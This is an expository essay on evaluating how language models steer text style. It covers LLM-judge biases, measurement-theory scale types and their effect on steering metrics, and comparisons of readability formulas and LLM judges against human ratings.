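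When an LLM judge rates a text, it is uncertain which features of the text influenced the rating. A formality rating might depend partly on the text's length or subject, and the judge's explanation is not a reliable record of how it arrived at the rating. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested LLM judges on chatbot answers in 2023 and found that some judges favoured longer answers and that their choice between two answers could depend on which came first. An evaluator can reduce the effect of order by asking twice with the texts swapped, but there is no equally simple remedy for length when a change in length is part of the behaviour being measured.

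A judge that rates texts from 0 to 4 in whole points has only five possible scores, so a small change in a text will often leave its rating the same, and a slightly larger one may move it by a quarter of the scale. Comparing two texts is more sensitive to small differences, but it shows only which text has more of the attribute. To place texts on an axis, an evaluator has to collect many comparisons and fit a statistical model to them. In the Bradley-Terry model, a standard choice, each text has a position, and the probability that the judge picks text A over text B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*))), where *a* and *b* are the positions of the two texts. If *a* is 2 higher than *b*, the judge picks A 88% of the time, so distance on this axis reflects how consistently the judge can tell two texts apart.

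## What measurement theory requires of a coordinate axis

An evaluator can always subtract one score from another, but the difference describes the texts only under certain conditions. Measurement theory is the study of those conditions, and much of it grew out of a dispute in psychology. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensations, such as how loud a tone seems. After seven years of debate its 19 members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" means.

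Stevens, a psychologist whose loudness scale the committee had examined, then proposed a way to settle the matter in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects according to rules. He argued that different rules produce different kinds of scale, and that the kind of scale determines which arithmetic operations are justified.

### From comparisons to numbers

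Later theorists expressed this idea mathematically in the representational theory of measurement. Its standard work is the three-volume *Foundations of Measurement*, which Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky began to publish in 1971. Luce and Suppes give a shorter account in *Representational Measurement Theory*.

The theory starts with comparisons made without numbers, such as laying two rods side by side to see which is longer. These comparisons must be transitive: if rod *a* is at least as long as *b*, and *b* is at least as long as *c*, then *a* is at least as long as *c*. They must also be connected, so that for any two rods, one is at least as long as the other. An order with both properties is called a weak order.

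A scale is a function φ that assigns numbers to the rods in a way that preserves this order:

*a* is at least as long as *b* if and only if φ(*a*) ≥ φ(*b*)

Mathematicians call such a structure-preserving function a homomorphism. Rods can also be laid end to end, and the number for the combined rod is the sum of the numbers for its parts. This makes the centimetres on a ruler equal, since each is a copy of the same short length.

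A representation theorem gives the properties that comparisons between objects must have for a numerical function to represent them. A uniqueness theorem gives the ways in which two such functions can differ. For length, they can differ only by a positive multiplier, as metres and feet do. A change that turns one such function into another is called a permissible transformation, and Stevens's four types of scale differ in which transformations they permit.

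| Scale | Permissible transformations | What they leave unchanged | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps different classes apart | Which objects are in the same class | Football shirt numbers |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Order, and which object is the median | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | *ax* + *b*, with *a* above 0 | Ratios of differences, and which of two groups has the higher mean | Celsius temperature |
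| Ratio | *ax*, with *a* above 0 | Ratios | Length |

Luce and Suppes add the absolute scale, which permits no transformation at all. Counts and probabilities are examples.

In measurement theory, a statement is meaningful if no permissible transformation of the scale changes whether it is true. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) gives the example "a mouse weighs more than an elephant", which is meaningful because it is false in both kilograms and pounds.

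Their example uses sparkling wine, which European rules sort into ordered categories by sugar content. One winery makes two bottles of extra brut and one each of brut, extra dry and sec. Another makes three bottles of the driest category, one of brut and one of demi-sec. If each category is numbered by its upper sugar limit, the first winery has the higher average (14.6 against 14.2). Squaring the numbers keeps the categories in the same order, but now the second winery does (534.2 against 305.8). The statement that the first winery has the higher average is therefore not meaningful, although it has the higher median both ways.

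### What kind of scale each scorer provides

Every scorer measures some property of a text. Words per sentence, for example, is a ratio scale of sentence length. We can accept that a model raised the Flesch-Kincaid grade by two and still doubt whether the grade measures reading difficulty and, if so, on what type of scale.

Even an ordinal scale requires a weak order among the texts. *Towards Ordinal Data Science* (Stumme, Dürrschnabel and Hanika, 2023) uses train connections to show how this can fail. One connection may be faster and another cheaper, so that neither is better overall. Formality may have the same problem, even though a single formality score ranks all texts. A precise technical note typed without capital letters has more deep formality but less surface formality than a neatly punctuated letter full of "it" and "there".

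Texts may also have no single order of difficulty. A welding manual can be easier than a laundry manual for welders and harder for laundry workers. Even if there is one correct order, Reading Ease and the Flesch-Kincaid grade cannot both be ordinal scales of difficulty, because they give opposite difficulty rankings for some pairs of texts.

Equal intervals are harder to justify. Equal steps on the Heylighen-Dewaele index represent equal changes in the balance of word classes, but not necessarily equal changes in formality. VADER's total and its normalized score rank texts in the same order but space them differently, and VADER's rules give no reason to prefer either as a scale of sentiment. The intervals of a formality regressor depend on how its human raters used the numbers from −3 to +3. Stumme and colleagues raise the same issue about German school marks, where the gap between "very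 good" and "good" may not equal the gap between "sufficient" and "fail". The issue also applies to an LLM judge that rates texts from 0 to 4.

With a sentiment classifier, the choice of interval can determine which of two models appears to have changed a text more. In the following invented example, the same classifier scores both models' output.

| Model | Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log-odds |
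|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 2.40 |

Model A changed the probability more, and model B changed the log-odds more. Log-odds increase with probability, so if the classifier provides only an ordinal scale of sentiment, both scales are equally legitimate. It is then meaningful to say that both models made their texts more positive, but not that one changed the sentiment more than the other.

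Probability is an absolute scale, but that alone doesn't make it the better scale for measuring how positive a text is. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, model A did more to raise the chance that a text would receive a positive label. That difference in probability doesn't measure how much more positive the text became.

### What each metric requires

For a request that concerns one axis, miscalibration is a ratio of two differences. Replacing every score *x* with *ax* + *b* leaves it unchanged, because *b* cancels in each difference and *a* cancels in the ratio:

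[(*ag* + *b*) − (*ao* + *b*)] ÷ [(*ag* + *b*) − (*as* + *b*)] = (*g* − *o*) ÷ (*g* − *s*)

An interval scale is enough for measuring miscalibration and steering error. Miscalibration is the same whether the evaluator uses school grades or rescales them to run from 0 to 1, provided no text falls outside that range. Steering error on one axis is a difference, so rescaling multiplies it by a positive constant. This changes its value but not which of two models has the smaller error.

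With several axes, each has its own *a* and *b*, and metrics that combine the axes can change with the choice of these constants. In the opening example, where the user asked only for more difficulty and the model also added formality, a corpus with *k* times the range of formality would give an orthogonality of 1 ÷ √(1 + *k*²). Doubling the range therefore lowers orthogonality from 0.71 to 0.45, while halving the range would raise it to 0.89.

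The range can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model responds to the same request by raising difficulty by 0.3 and length by 0.2 (286 words), without changing formality. Its orthogonality is 0.55, better than the first model's 0.71. If the corpus had twice the range of formality, the first model's score would improve to 0.45 and beat the second's 0.55. The texts the researchers had collected would then determine whether 286 extra words count as a worse side effect than 8.6 extra points of formality.

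When a request concerns difficulty alone, an orthogonality of exactly 0 means that the other scores did not change, and this holds however the scores are rescaled. An ordinal scale is therefore enough to detect a side effect, but not to compare its size with that of the requested change.

| Statement | What the axes must provide |
|---|---|
| The model made the text more formal | An ordinal scale |
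| The model made the text harder without changing its formality | Two ordinal scales |
| The model made three quarters of the requested change in difficulty | An interval scale |
| The model doubled the emotional intensity | A ratio scale |
| The side effect on formality was as large as the change in difficulty | Two interval scales with a common unit |

### Corpus ranges, clipping and bins

Chang and colleagues scale each axis of their goal-space so that a distance of 0.1 covers a tenth of the range of the middle 95% of scores in the corpus. That distance is 8.4 points for vocabulary diversity and 143 words for length. Publishers of ability tests do something similar when they convert the number of correct answers into a position within an age group. Luce and Suppes place such tests outside representational measurement because no axioms about the attribute support the conversion.

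A corpus-based unit can still support the limited claim that a side effect was large compared with how much these particular texts vary. How interesting this is depends on the corpus. About 36% of the texts were news articles, 35% came from books and 25% from a Reddit forum where people recount embarrassing experiences. The corpus lacked most other kinds of formal writing, such as contracts and scientific papers, which would probably have widened the range of formality.

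Practical decisions also shaped the length axis. Chang and colleagues divided book chapters into passages of about 30 sentences and excluded texts of more than 2,048 words to limit the cost of generating rewrites. The axis runs from 78 to 1,509 words. A higher word limit could have extended it, and 143 extra words would then have counted for less in every steering error.

Clipping scores at 0 and 1 also removes part of the order. A text at grade 13 and one at grade 18 both score 1 for difficulty. If the source is at grade 10.9 and the goal is grade 12.9, an output at grade 18 has a steering error of 0 on this axis, even though it overshot by more than five grades. Raising a text from grade 14 to grade 17 leaves its difficulty score unchanged.

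Chang and colleagues justify the limits by arguing that it makes no sense to ask for a more extreme version of an extreme text, since a very informal message cannot be made more informal. That may be reasonable for some messages, but English prose can be harder than grade 12.9, as several of the Navy passages were.

In *An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures*, Giner (2023) explains that the difference between two scores is a metric only if different objects always receive different scores. Otherwise it is a pseudometric, in which different objects can be at distance 0. Distance in goal-space would be a pseudometric even without clipping, because many texts share the same four scores. Clipping also puts some texts with different original scores at distance 0.

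The bins add assumptions about what "slightly" and "much" mean. In raw units, "slightly" covers changes of up to 2.0 grades or 5.7 points of formality, and "much" begins at about 5 grades or 14 points. Using these cut points everywhere assumes that "slightly" means the same share of every axis, and the same number of grades for a children's story as for a newspaper editorial. Chang and colleagues expect some miscalibration because a model may interpret the words differently.

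Sorting changes into bins hides differences within a bin and exaggerates small differences across its edges. Changes of 0.21 and 0.49 fall into the same bin, while changes of 0.19 and 0.21 fall into different ones. The bins are also only ordered categories. To calculate a distance between them, an evaluator has to assign each bin a number, and the words "slightly" and "much" do not determine how far apart those numbers should be.

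### How an axis could earn equal intervals

Length can be measured in equal units because people can lay rods end to end, but this does not work for texts, since joining two texts at grade 5 produces a longer text that is still at grade 5. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published another way to obtain equal units, additive conjoint measurement, which needs only an ordering of combinations of two factors.

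Reading difficulty could serve as an example, with sentence length and word length as the factors. Suppose readers compare texts that differ only in these two respects, and they find that:

1. 20-word sentences with 1.3 syllables per word are at least as hard as 10-word sentences with 1.5 syllables per word.
2. 30-word sentences with 1.5 syllables per word are at least as hard as 20-word sentences with 1.7 syllables per word.

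If difficulty is the sum of a contribution from sentence length and a contribution from word length, then adding the two inequalities and cancelling the terms common to both sides shows that texts with 30-word sentences and 1.3 syllables per word must be at least as hard as texts with 10-word sentences and 1.7 syllables per word. This condition is called double cancellation. If readers consistently found the opposite, difficulty could not be the sum of two such contributions, whatever their values.

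Longer words must also change difficulty in the same direction at every sentence length. If the order of difficulty meets these conditions and some technical ones, each sentence length and each word length has a numerical contribution, and the contributions form interval scales with a common unit. Flesch-Kincaid grades meet the conditions automatically because the formula is a sum. Only readers' judgements or comprehension results can show whether difficulty itself meets them.

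Even when two factors can be shown to combine by addition, the choice of scale is partly a convention. Luce and Narens (1983) explain that an equally satisfactory scale makes the same factors combine by multiplication, and that taking logarithms converts the multiplicative scale into the additive one. Physicists conventionally use the multiplicative scale for quantities such as mass. Equal differences on the additive scale are equal ratios on the multiplicative one, so an evaluator who subtracts scores has to use the additive scale.

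The same method could in principle provide a common unit for difficulty and formality. People would compare two outputs that differ in both attributes and judge which departs further from a request. Their choices would show how many points of unwanted formality are as bad as one missing grade of difficulty. Researchers could then base the weights in steering error on what users want instead of on the spread of a corpus.

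The best-known claim to an equal-interval scale of text difficulty is the one made for Lexile measures, which the American company MetaMetrics assigns to both readers and texts. The claim rests on the Rasch model, in which the probability that a reader answers a question correctly is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*b* − *d*)))

where *b* is the reader's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. The log-odds of a correct answer are simply *b* − *d*. Raising the difficulty by 1 lowers the log-odds by 1 for every reader, at every level of ability. Supporters of the model regard it as a version of conjoint measurement that allows for chance, with ability and difficulty as the two factors. MetaMetrics fixes the unit by defining one Lexile as a thousandth of the difference in difficulty between beginners' primers and an encyclopedia.

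*Measurement Theory*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes an objection from Klaas Sijtsma, Joel Michell and Andrew Kyngdon that standard psychometric practice may not be able to show that psychological attributes are quantities. Kyngdon argued that conjoint measurement starts from an observed order among objects, whereas the Rasch model starts from probabilities, which are already numbers and are not directly observed.

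Michell described a paradox in the Rasch model. If readers made no chance errors, each would answer every question below their ability correctly and fail every question above it. The results would put readers and questions in order but would contain no information about the distances between them. The model's equal intervals therefore come entirely from the pattern of chance errors, and a test precise enough to remove those errors would also remove the intervals. Defenders can fairly reply that chance errors are a real and regular feature of reading, and that the model makes predictions about them that could be false. But those predictions need testing for the particular readers and texts. The model would fail such a test for the welders and laundry workers, because no single difficulty for each manual could fit both groups.

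Software uses a formula based on sentence length and word frequency to compute a new text's Lexile measure, without giving the text to readers. Even if the Rasch model yields an interval scale for the difficulty of test questions, the text measures share its intervals only if the formula's predictions are equally accurate and rise linearly with that difficulty along the whole scale.

Pairwise judgements offer a more direct method. In the 19th century, Gustav Fechner measured sensation by counting just noticeable differences, the smallest increases in a stimulus that people can reliably detect. Luce and Suppes object that he assumed these steps were equal without showing that they were. L. L. Thurstone revived the approach in 1927 by assuming that a stimulus produces a slightly different impression each time and that these impressions follow a normal distribution. The Bradley-Terry model uses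 a logistic curve instead.

The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models have the advantage of being testable. If judges prefer text A to B 88% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that they will prefer A to C 98.2% of the time. Thurstone's model, with normal distributions of equal spread, predicts 99.1%. A result of 90% would count against both. Distinguishing between the two models would take a very large number of judgements, so data that fit one will usually fit the other, and the distances between texts depend partly on which model is assumed.

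Pairwise scaling also has a unit that makes sense on any axis, which is how consistently judges notice a difference. If judges notice a side effect on formality 88% of the time, and a requested change in difficulty just as often, the two are equally noticeable, though they may not matter equally to the user. Noticeability is also not always stable. Luce and Suppes report that when people have to identify which of several signals they have received, the estimated spread of their impressions is about three times as large with seven possible signals as with two.

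Best-worst scaling obtains comparisons with fewer judgments than asking about each pair separately. A judge looks at four texts and picks, for example, the most formal and the least formal. These two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. A common score is the share of times a text was chosen as most formal minus the share of times it was chosen as least formal. This score runs from −1 to 1 and depends on which other texts appear in the comparisons. A text that is always chosen as most formal scores 1 whether it wins narrowly or by a wide margin, so the intervals between scores cannot be trusted without a statistical model.

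### Whether averages need an interval scale

Evaluators usually average scores over hundreds of outputs, and researchers have argued since Stevens about when this is allowed. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains Stevens's principle, which was to use only statistics that do not depend on an arbitrary choice between legitimate scales. This rules out means on ordinal scales. Stevens did not enforce the principle strictly, conceding that such "illegal" calculations often lead to fruitful results and that outlawing them would probably serve no good purpose.

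Others rejected the principle itself. In 1953, Frederic Lord replied with a story about a statistician who averages football shirt numbers because the numbers "don't remember where they came from". Velleman and Wilkinson complained in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that designers of statistical software were reviving Stevens's types without addressing the early criticisms of them.

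The argument recently resumed in information retrieval, the study of search systems. Researchers there often score a list of search results by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first relevant result is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second, 1/3 if it is in third, and so on. They average these scores over many queries. Norbert Fuhr objected in 2017 that the score drops by 0.5 between first and second place, the same as between second place and finding no relevant result.

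Ferrante and colleagues conclude that most popular retrieval measures are not interval scales and propose a remedy called intervalization. They list all possible results of a given length, sort them by the original measure, and use each one's position as its new score. On standard test collections, switching to the intervalized measures changed an average of 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly. This is good evidence that the choice of scale matters in practice, but it cannot show that the intervalized scores are better.

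Moffat (2022) argues in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* that intervalized measures, whose possible scores are evenly spaced, are often worse than the originals. He compares a retrieval measure to a university's pay scale, on which four ranks of professor earn $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The ranks are ordinal and the salaries are unevenly spaced, but the average salary is a sensible figure because the university pays those amounts. Reciprocal rank could be equally sensible if users valued search results in those proportions. Intervalization would treat a relevant result's drop from 99th to 100th place as being as serious as a drop from first to second, which few users would accept.

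*Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2022) makes two arguments. First, an interval scale must satisfy a solvability condition, which means that whenever one difference is larger than another, some object must mark off the smaller difference within the larger one. Ferrante and colleagues take this to require equal spacing, which the salaries and reciprocal ranks lack. Second, Moffat uses "meaningful" in its everyday sense, but a good reason for choosing certain numbers does not guarantee that a conclusion will still hold after a permissible transformation. Giner attributes the dispute to different starting points, since only Ferrante and colleagues assume the representational theory.

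Moffat's argument about spacing is the stronger one. Ferrante and colleagues themselves illustrate interval scales with unevenly spaced temperatures of 2, 2, 4, 8 and 36 degrees, and they don't object to averaging them. Solvability concerns the objects that could exist, not the ones that were measured. It poses little difficulty for formulas applied to long texts, where small edits can produce almost any intermediate score. It is more of a problem for an LLM judge with only five possible ratings.

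Moffat's requirement that the numbers have an outside reason is a useful test of text scores, though some meet it better than others. The Flesch-Kincaid grade is anchored to the reading grades of the Navy recruits, so an average grade can be interpreted even if the prediction is imprecise. If sentiment probabilities are accurate, their average is the expected share of texts that would be labelled positive. The equal weights in the Heylighen-Dewaele index and the constant 15 in VADER's squashing step have no comparable anchor.

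An anchor also justifies conclusions only about the quantity it refers to. Moffat notes that a $50 rise may mean as much to a junior professor as a $100 rise means to a better-paid one, so the salary scale is not a scale of satisfaction. Similarly, a scale of required reading grades may not be a scale of how much harder a text feels.

The two positions diverge on SteerEval, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, which takes the harmonic mean of 0-to-4 ratings for the target concept, instruction-following and fluency. An output rated 4, 4 and 1 scores 2.00 and loses to one rated 3, 2 and 2, which scores 2.25. If the same five categories were numbered 1 to 5, the ratings would be 5, 5 and 2 against 4, 3 and 3, and the first output would win by 3.33 to 3.27. Ferrante and colleagues would say that a harmonic mean needs a ratio scale, which these ratings do not provide. Moffat could defend the original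 numbering if 0 stands for a complete failure that ought to cancel everything else. But that defence explains only the position of the zero, and the result also depends on whether a 4 is twice as good as a 2.

Intervalization is less helpful for texts than for search results. There is no finite list of possible texts to sort, so an evaluator would have to rank them within a corpus. If 4,000 texts lay between grades 6 and 8 and only 400 between grades 10 and 12, a rise from grade 6 to 8 would count ten times as much as a rise from grade 10 to 12. This would measure how many texts a rewrite had passed in the ranking, which is clear but not obviously closer to a change in difficulty than the difference in grades. The result would also depend even more on the choice of corpus.

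Averages of the steering metrics can also rank models differently depending on the scale used. Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested movement and the actual one, and an evaluator could just as well report the angle. Suppose one model produces two outputs with orthogonalities of 0 and 1, and another produces two with 0.6 each. The first model has the better (lower) average orthogonality, at 0.5 against 0.6. But if its outputs moved at 0 and 90 degrees to the request and the second model's both moved at 37 degrees, the second model has the better average angle, at 37 degrees against 45. Chang and colleagues mostly report medians, which largely avoid this problem, but they use means for their fine-tuned model to capture changes in the worst cases.

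Significance tests can make similar assumptions. Chang and colleagues use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the sizes of the differences between paired results and therefore, according to Ferrante and colleagues, requires an interval scale. The sign test uses only which model had the smaller steering error on each request, but that can still depend on how the axes are scaled.

Stephen Robertson, a retrieval researcher whom Ferrante and colleagues quote, suggested trying several versions of a measure to see whether the conclusion changes, if there is no special reason to believe that one version has equal intervals. For a sentiment classifier, an evaluator can compare models by probability and then by log-odds. For goal-space, the evaluator can widen and narrow the range of each axis and recompute the metrics from the raw scores, without generating new text.

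## Readability scores compared with human ratings

The usual way to check a readability score is to have people rate how easy a set of texts is to read, then correlate their ratings with the score. This mostly tests the least demanding of the four claims, that the score puts texts in the right order. Published results range from almost no agreement to very close agreement, and much of this variation comes from the choice of texts.

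### Sixty summaries of scientific papers

Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, tested readability formulas on plain language summaries, which explain specialist documents to people outside the field. They surveyed 18 papers about producing such summaries and found that the Flesch-Kincaid grade was the most popular measure. They then took 60 summaries of ten scientific papers from a dataset by Tal August and colleagues (2024). Experts had written two summaries of each paper, and the language model GPT-3 had written four. Crowd workers had rated the summaries' reading ease from 1 to 5.

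Cachola and colleagues compared the average ratings with eight formulas and five LLM judges. The table shows some of the results, with signs set so that a positive number means agreement.

| Scorer | Pearson's r | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (lowest r among the judges) | 0.45 | 0.34 |
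| Mistral 7B | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (highest r among the judges) | 0.56 | 0.35 |

A tau of 0.08 means that the Flesch-Kincaid grade ordered about 54% of the pairs as the raters did, when guessing would get 50%.

Sixty texts is a small sample. Fisher's transformation, *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)), gives a rough 95% interval for a correlation. The standard error of *z* is about 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3), or 0.13 here. Converted back to correlations, the intervals are −0.10 to 0.40 for the Flesch-Kincaid grade, 0.13 to 0.57 for Dale-Chall and 0.36 to 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B. The real intervals are probably wider, because six summaries of the same paper are not independent.

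These data are good evidence that the Flesch-Kincaid grade is not a strong measure of reading ease for such summaries, but they don't show that it is worthless. They also can't establish that the best judge beats the best formulas. A test for comparing correlations on the same texts gave p = 0.02 for Llama 3.3 70B against the Flesch-Kincaid grade, but p = 0.14 against Dale-Chall. Even the first result would not be significant after a strict correction for the 40 such comparisons between judges and formulas.

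Cachola and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak correlations. One is that formulas and raters use different definitions of readability. The formulas estimate the schooling a text requires, whereas a plain language summary is readable if an adult outside the field understands the main idea. The other is measurement error, meaning that the formulas would be inaccurate even with the right definition. One summary introduces "acute respiratory distress syndrome" and immediately explains it as a very serious lung disease. Raters gave the summary 4.05 out of 5, but its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 13.9, or college level. The formula counts the syllables in the technical term but doesn't measure whether the term is explained.

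Readability formulas can also rate an easy text as harder than a difficult one. A summary about wind turbines from a science journal for children has a grade of 16.5, while a medical abstract about measuring glycochenodeoxycholic acid in blood serum has a grade of 10.0. Cachola and colleagues attribute the abstract's low grade to its many abbreviations, which count as short words. Its one-word headings, such as "Introduction.", probably lower the grade too, since each counts as a sentence.

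### Five datasets and the raters' reasons

Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Readability Reconsidered*, with more than 20 scorers and five English datasets. They report tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties. Positive values in this table again mean agreement.

| Texts | Human standard | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Number of difficult words | Best LLM judge |
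|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 summaries of scientific papers | Level intended by a science writer | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 literary and informational excerpts (CLEAR) | Choices between pairs of texts | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 897 explanations written by GPT-4 | Majority label of three raters | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 117 hand-curated explanations | Level from elementary to graduate | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
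| 2,295 school science explanations | School grade | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The first and last rows compare scores with the level a writer or curriculum aimed for, which is related to readers' ratings but not the same. The first row also uses material from August and colleagues, so its low figure is not fully independent of the low figure Cachola and colleagues found.

The LLM judges had the best average ranks across the datasets, but tau-b gives some of them an advantage. Two of the three judges answered only "elementary", "high school" or "graduate". If the human standard also has three equally common levels, a judge that always chose the right one would score 1. A formula that put every text from a lower level below every text from a higher one would score at most √(2/3) ≈ 0.82, because it also separates texts within a level. This advantage doesn't explain the whole gap, because on the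 CLEAR excerpts, which have continuous human scores, the best judge scored 0.59 and the best formula 0.38.

On four of the five datasets, a simple count did at least as well as the popular formulas. The number of difficult words was the best of these counts overall. The Flesch-Kincaid grade and Reading Ease both use average sentence length and average syllables per word, but on the scientific summaries Reading Ease had a tau of 0.32, twice that of the grade. The harder summaries had slightly shorter sentences (tau −0.15), which hurts the grade more because it gives sentence length more weight.

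Belem and colleagues classified the reasons raters gave for their labels on 90 of the GPT-4 explanations. Raters most often cited wording and terminology, which supports formulas that use word difficulty. But they also cited features that a word count doesn't directly capture. They justified the high school and graduate labels by when in the curriculum a student would meet the topic, and the elementary label by the presence of examples and analogies.

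A model trained to score readability does not necessarily match human ratings. One group of developers built two models, one to rate "readability" and the other to rate "professionalism", meaning the expertise a text demands. On both sets of explanations, the readability model had a correlation of 0.00 with the levels humans assigned, while the professionalism model reached 0.51 and 0.67. Belem and colleagues suspect that the readability model mostly responds to clarity and correct grammar, which nearly all the explanations had.

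### Why the correlations vary so much

A correlation depends on how much the texts differ as well as on how good the scorer is. This is called range restriction. Suppose a formula has a correlation *r* with human ratings over a wide range of texts, and an evaluator then uses a narrower set whose scores have only *u* times the original standard deviation. If the relationship is a straight line and the formula's errors stay the same size, the new correlation is

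*r*′ = *ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

A correlation of 0.70 falls to 0.44 when the spread is halved and to 0.24 when it is quartered, even though the formula is no less accurate for any single text. A narrow range of human ratings has a similar effect. In Cachola and colleagues' data, 66% of the individual ratings were 4 or 5.

Disagreement among raters also limits correlations. In *Measuring and Modifying the Readability of English Texts with GPT-4*, Trott and Rivière (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo rate all 4,724 CLEAR excerpts from 1 to 100. Its ratings correlated with the human scores at 0.76, while two random halves of the human data correlated at 0.63. This difference doesn't show that the model judges readability better than people do, because each half contains fewer judgements and is therefore noisier than the full set. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the combined human scores have a reliability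 of 2 × 0.63 ÷ 1.63 = 0.77. A perfect scorer would correlate with them at about √0.77 = 0.88, which is higher than GPT-4 Turbo's 0.76.

Noisy human ratings can also make an automatic judge look better than it is. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined a task in which five people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Over the whole dataset, an LLM judge agreed with the majority label (0.72) about as well as the people agreed with one another (0.70). On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the judge's agreement with their label was only 0.83. The people's score on those items is 1 by construction, but the judge still sometimes disagreed with a unanimous label. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for items with high and low agreement. They add that readability is partly a matter of perception, so some disagreement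 reflects real differences between readers.

Text length alone can correlate with human ratings. GPT-4 tended to write longer explanations for more advanced readers, and on those explanations word count had a tau of 0.46 with the human labels, higher than the Flesch-Kincaid grade. On the hand-curated explanations, the tau for word count was only 0.15. Length therefore inflates the GPT-4 results for any score that rises with it, such as the number of difficult words, and such a score would be misleading for a model that pads its answers.

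Topic may similarly explain part of the LLM judges' lead. In a dataset that runs from animal stories to organic chemistry, a judge can use a text's topic, as well as its writing, to estimate how difficult it is. This is legitimate if readability includes what a reader has to know already. But when a model rewrites a text, the topic stays the same, so it can't help a judge tell which version is easier to read.

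Whether LLM judges beat readability formulas depends on the dataset. GPT-4's success on CLEAR had suggested that they do in general, but Grossman and Chen (2026), in *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, applied much the same prompting method to open models on 14 datasets in six languages, and it beat the best formula on only six of the datasets. Averaged over all 14, the judges scored 0.595 and the formulas 0.599. On individual datasets with human ratings, the formulas' correlations ranged from 0.16 for Greek language textbooks to 0.74 for French sentences.

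### Agreement on levels and agreement on changes

Most of these correlations measure how well scores and human ratings agree on the difficulty of each text compared with other texts. Evaluating steering requires the change in score after a model rewrites a text to match the change a reader would notice. A scorer can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

Suppose ten articles differ widely in difficulty and a model makes each one slightly easier. The 20 texts form 190 pairs, and only ten of these pair an article with its own rewrite. A scorer that orders the other 180 pairs correctly but gets all ten rewrites backwards has a tau of (180 − 10) ÷ 190 = 0.89. An evaluator would take this as excellent validation, then report that every rewrite was harder than its original. In the study by Cachola and colleagues, only 150 of the 1,770 pairs compare two summaries of the same paper,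 so the correlations also mostly reflect how well a score orders summaries of different papers.

Agreement on changes may be better or worse than agreement on levels. Every version of the lung disease summary has to name the disease, and if the long name adds about the same amount to each version's grade, this error cancels when the evaluator subtracts one grade from another. Errors specific to one version remain, and if the source and the rewrite have independent errors of the same typical size, the error in their difference is √2 times as large. The real change is also often much smaller than the differences between unrelated texts.

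Cardon and Doğruöz (2025), in *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification*, tested 1,066 linguistic features and eight readability formulas on 600 automatically simplified sentences, each rated by 15 crowd workers. They correlated the ratings with each measure's value for the simplified sentence, and with the difference in value between the original and simplified sentences. The strongest correlation with rated simplicity was 0.20 for the values and 0.22 for the differences. No formula was among the ten most strongly correlated measures in either case.

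The slight advantage for differences is unsurprising, since the workers judged whether the new sentence was easier than the original. The team that collected these ratings had already reported in 2021 that the Flesch-Kincaid grade correlated with them at only 0.12. This was a hard test, because the formula was designed for passages rather than single sentences and the systems often made only small edits. But an evaluator who steers a model "slightly" may be looking for changes that are just as small.

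Larger changes are easier to detect. Three of Grossman and Chen's datasets consist of pairs in which one text is known to be easier. The best formula picked the easier text 86% of the time for English articles paired with versions from Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children, and 89% of the time for French articles. For pairs of short sentences from simplification systems, many of which differed by only one or two words, it was right 56% of the time. With the earlier prompting method, the LLM judge chose correctly in only 32% of the sentence pairs, because it often gave both sentences the same rating and a tie counted as an error. Using the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, raised this to about 56%, about the same as the formula.

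Results are similar on two collections of articles rewritten at several levels. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, Thieffry and Martinc (2026) report Spearman's rho (Pearson's r computed on ranks). The Flesch-Kincaid grade reaches 0.91 on Newsela, where editors rewrite news stories for different school grades, and 0.56 on OneStopEnglish, which has three levels for language learners. Average sentence length alone did better on both, at about 0.95 and 0.60. Thieffry and Martinc warn that shortening sentences is one of the main edits Newsela's editors make, so sentence length largely reflects the editing procedure. The same could happen with a steered model. If it responds to "make this easier" by splitting sentences, the grade will track its edits closely whether or not readers find the text much easier.

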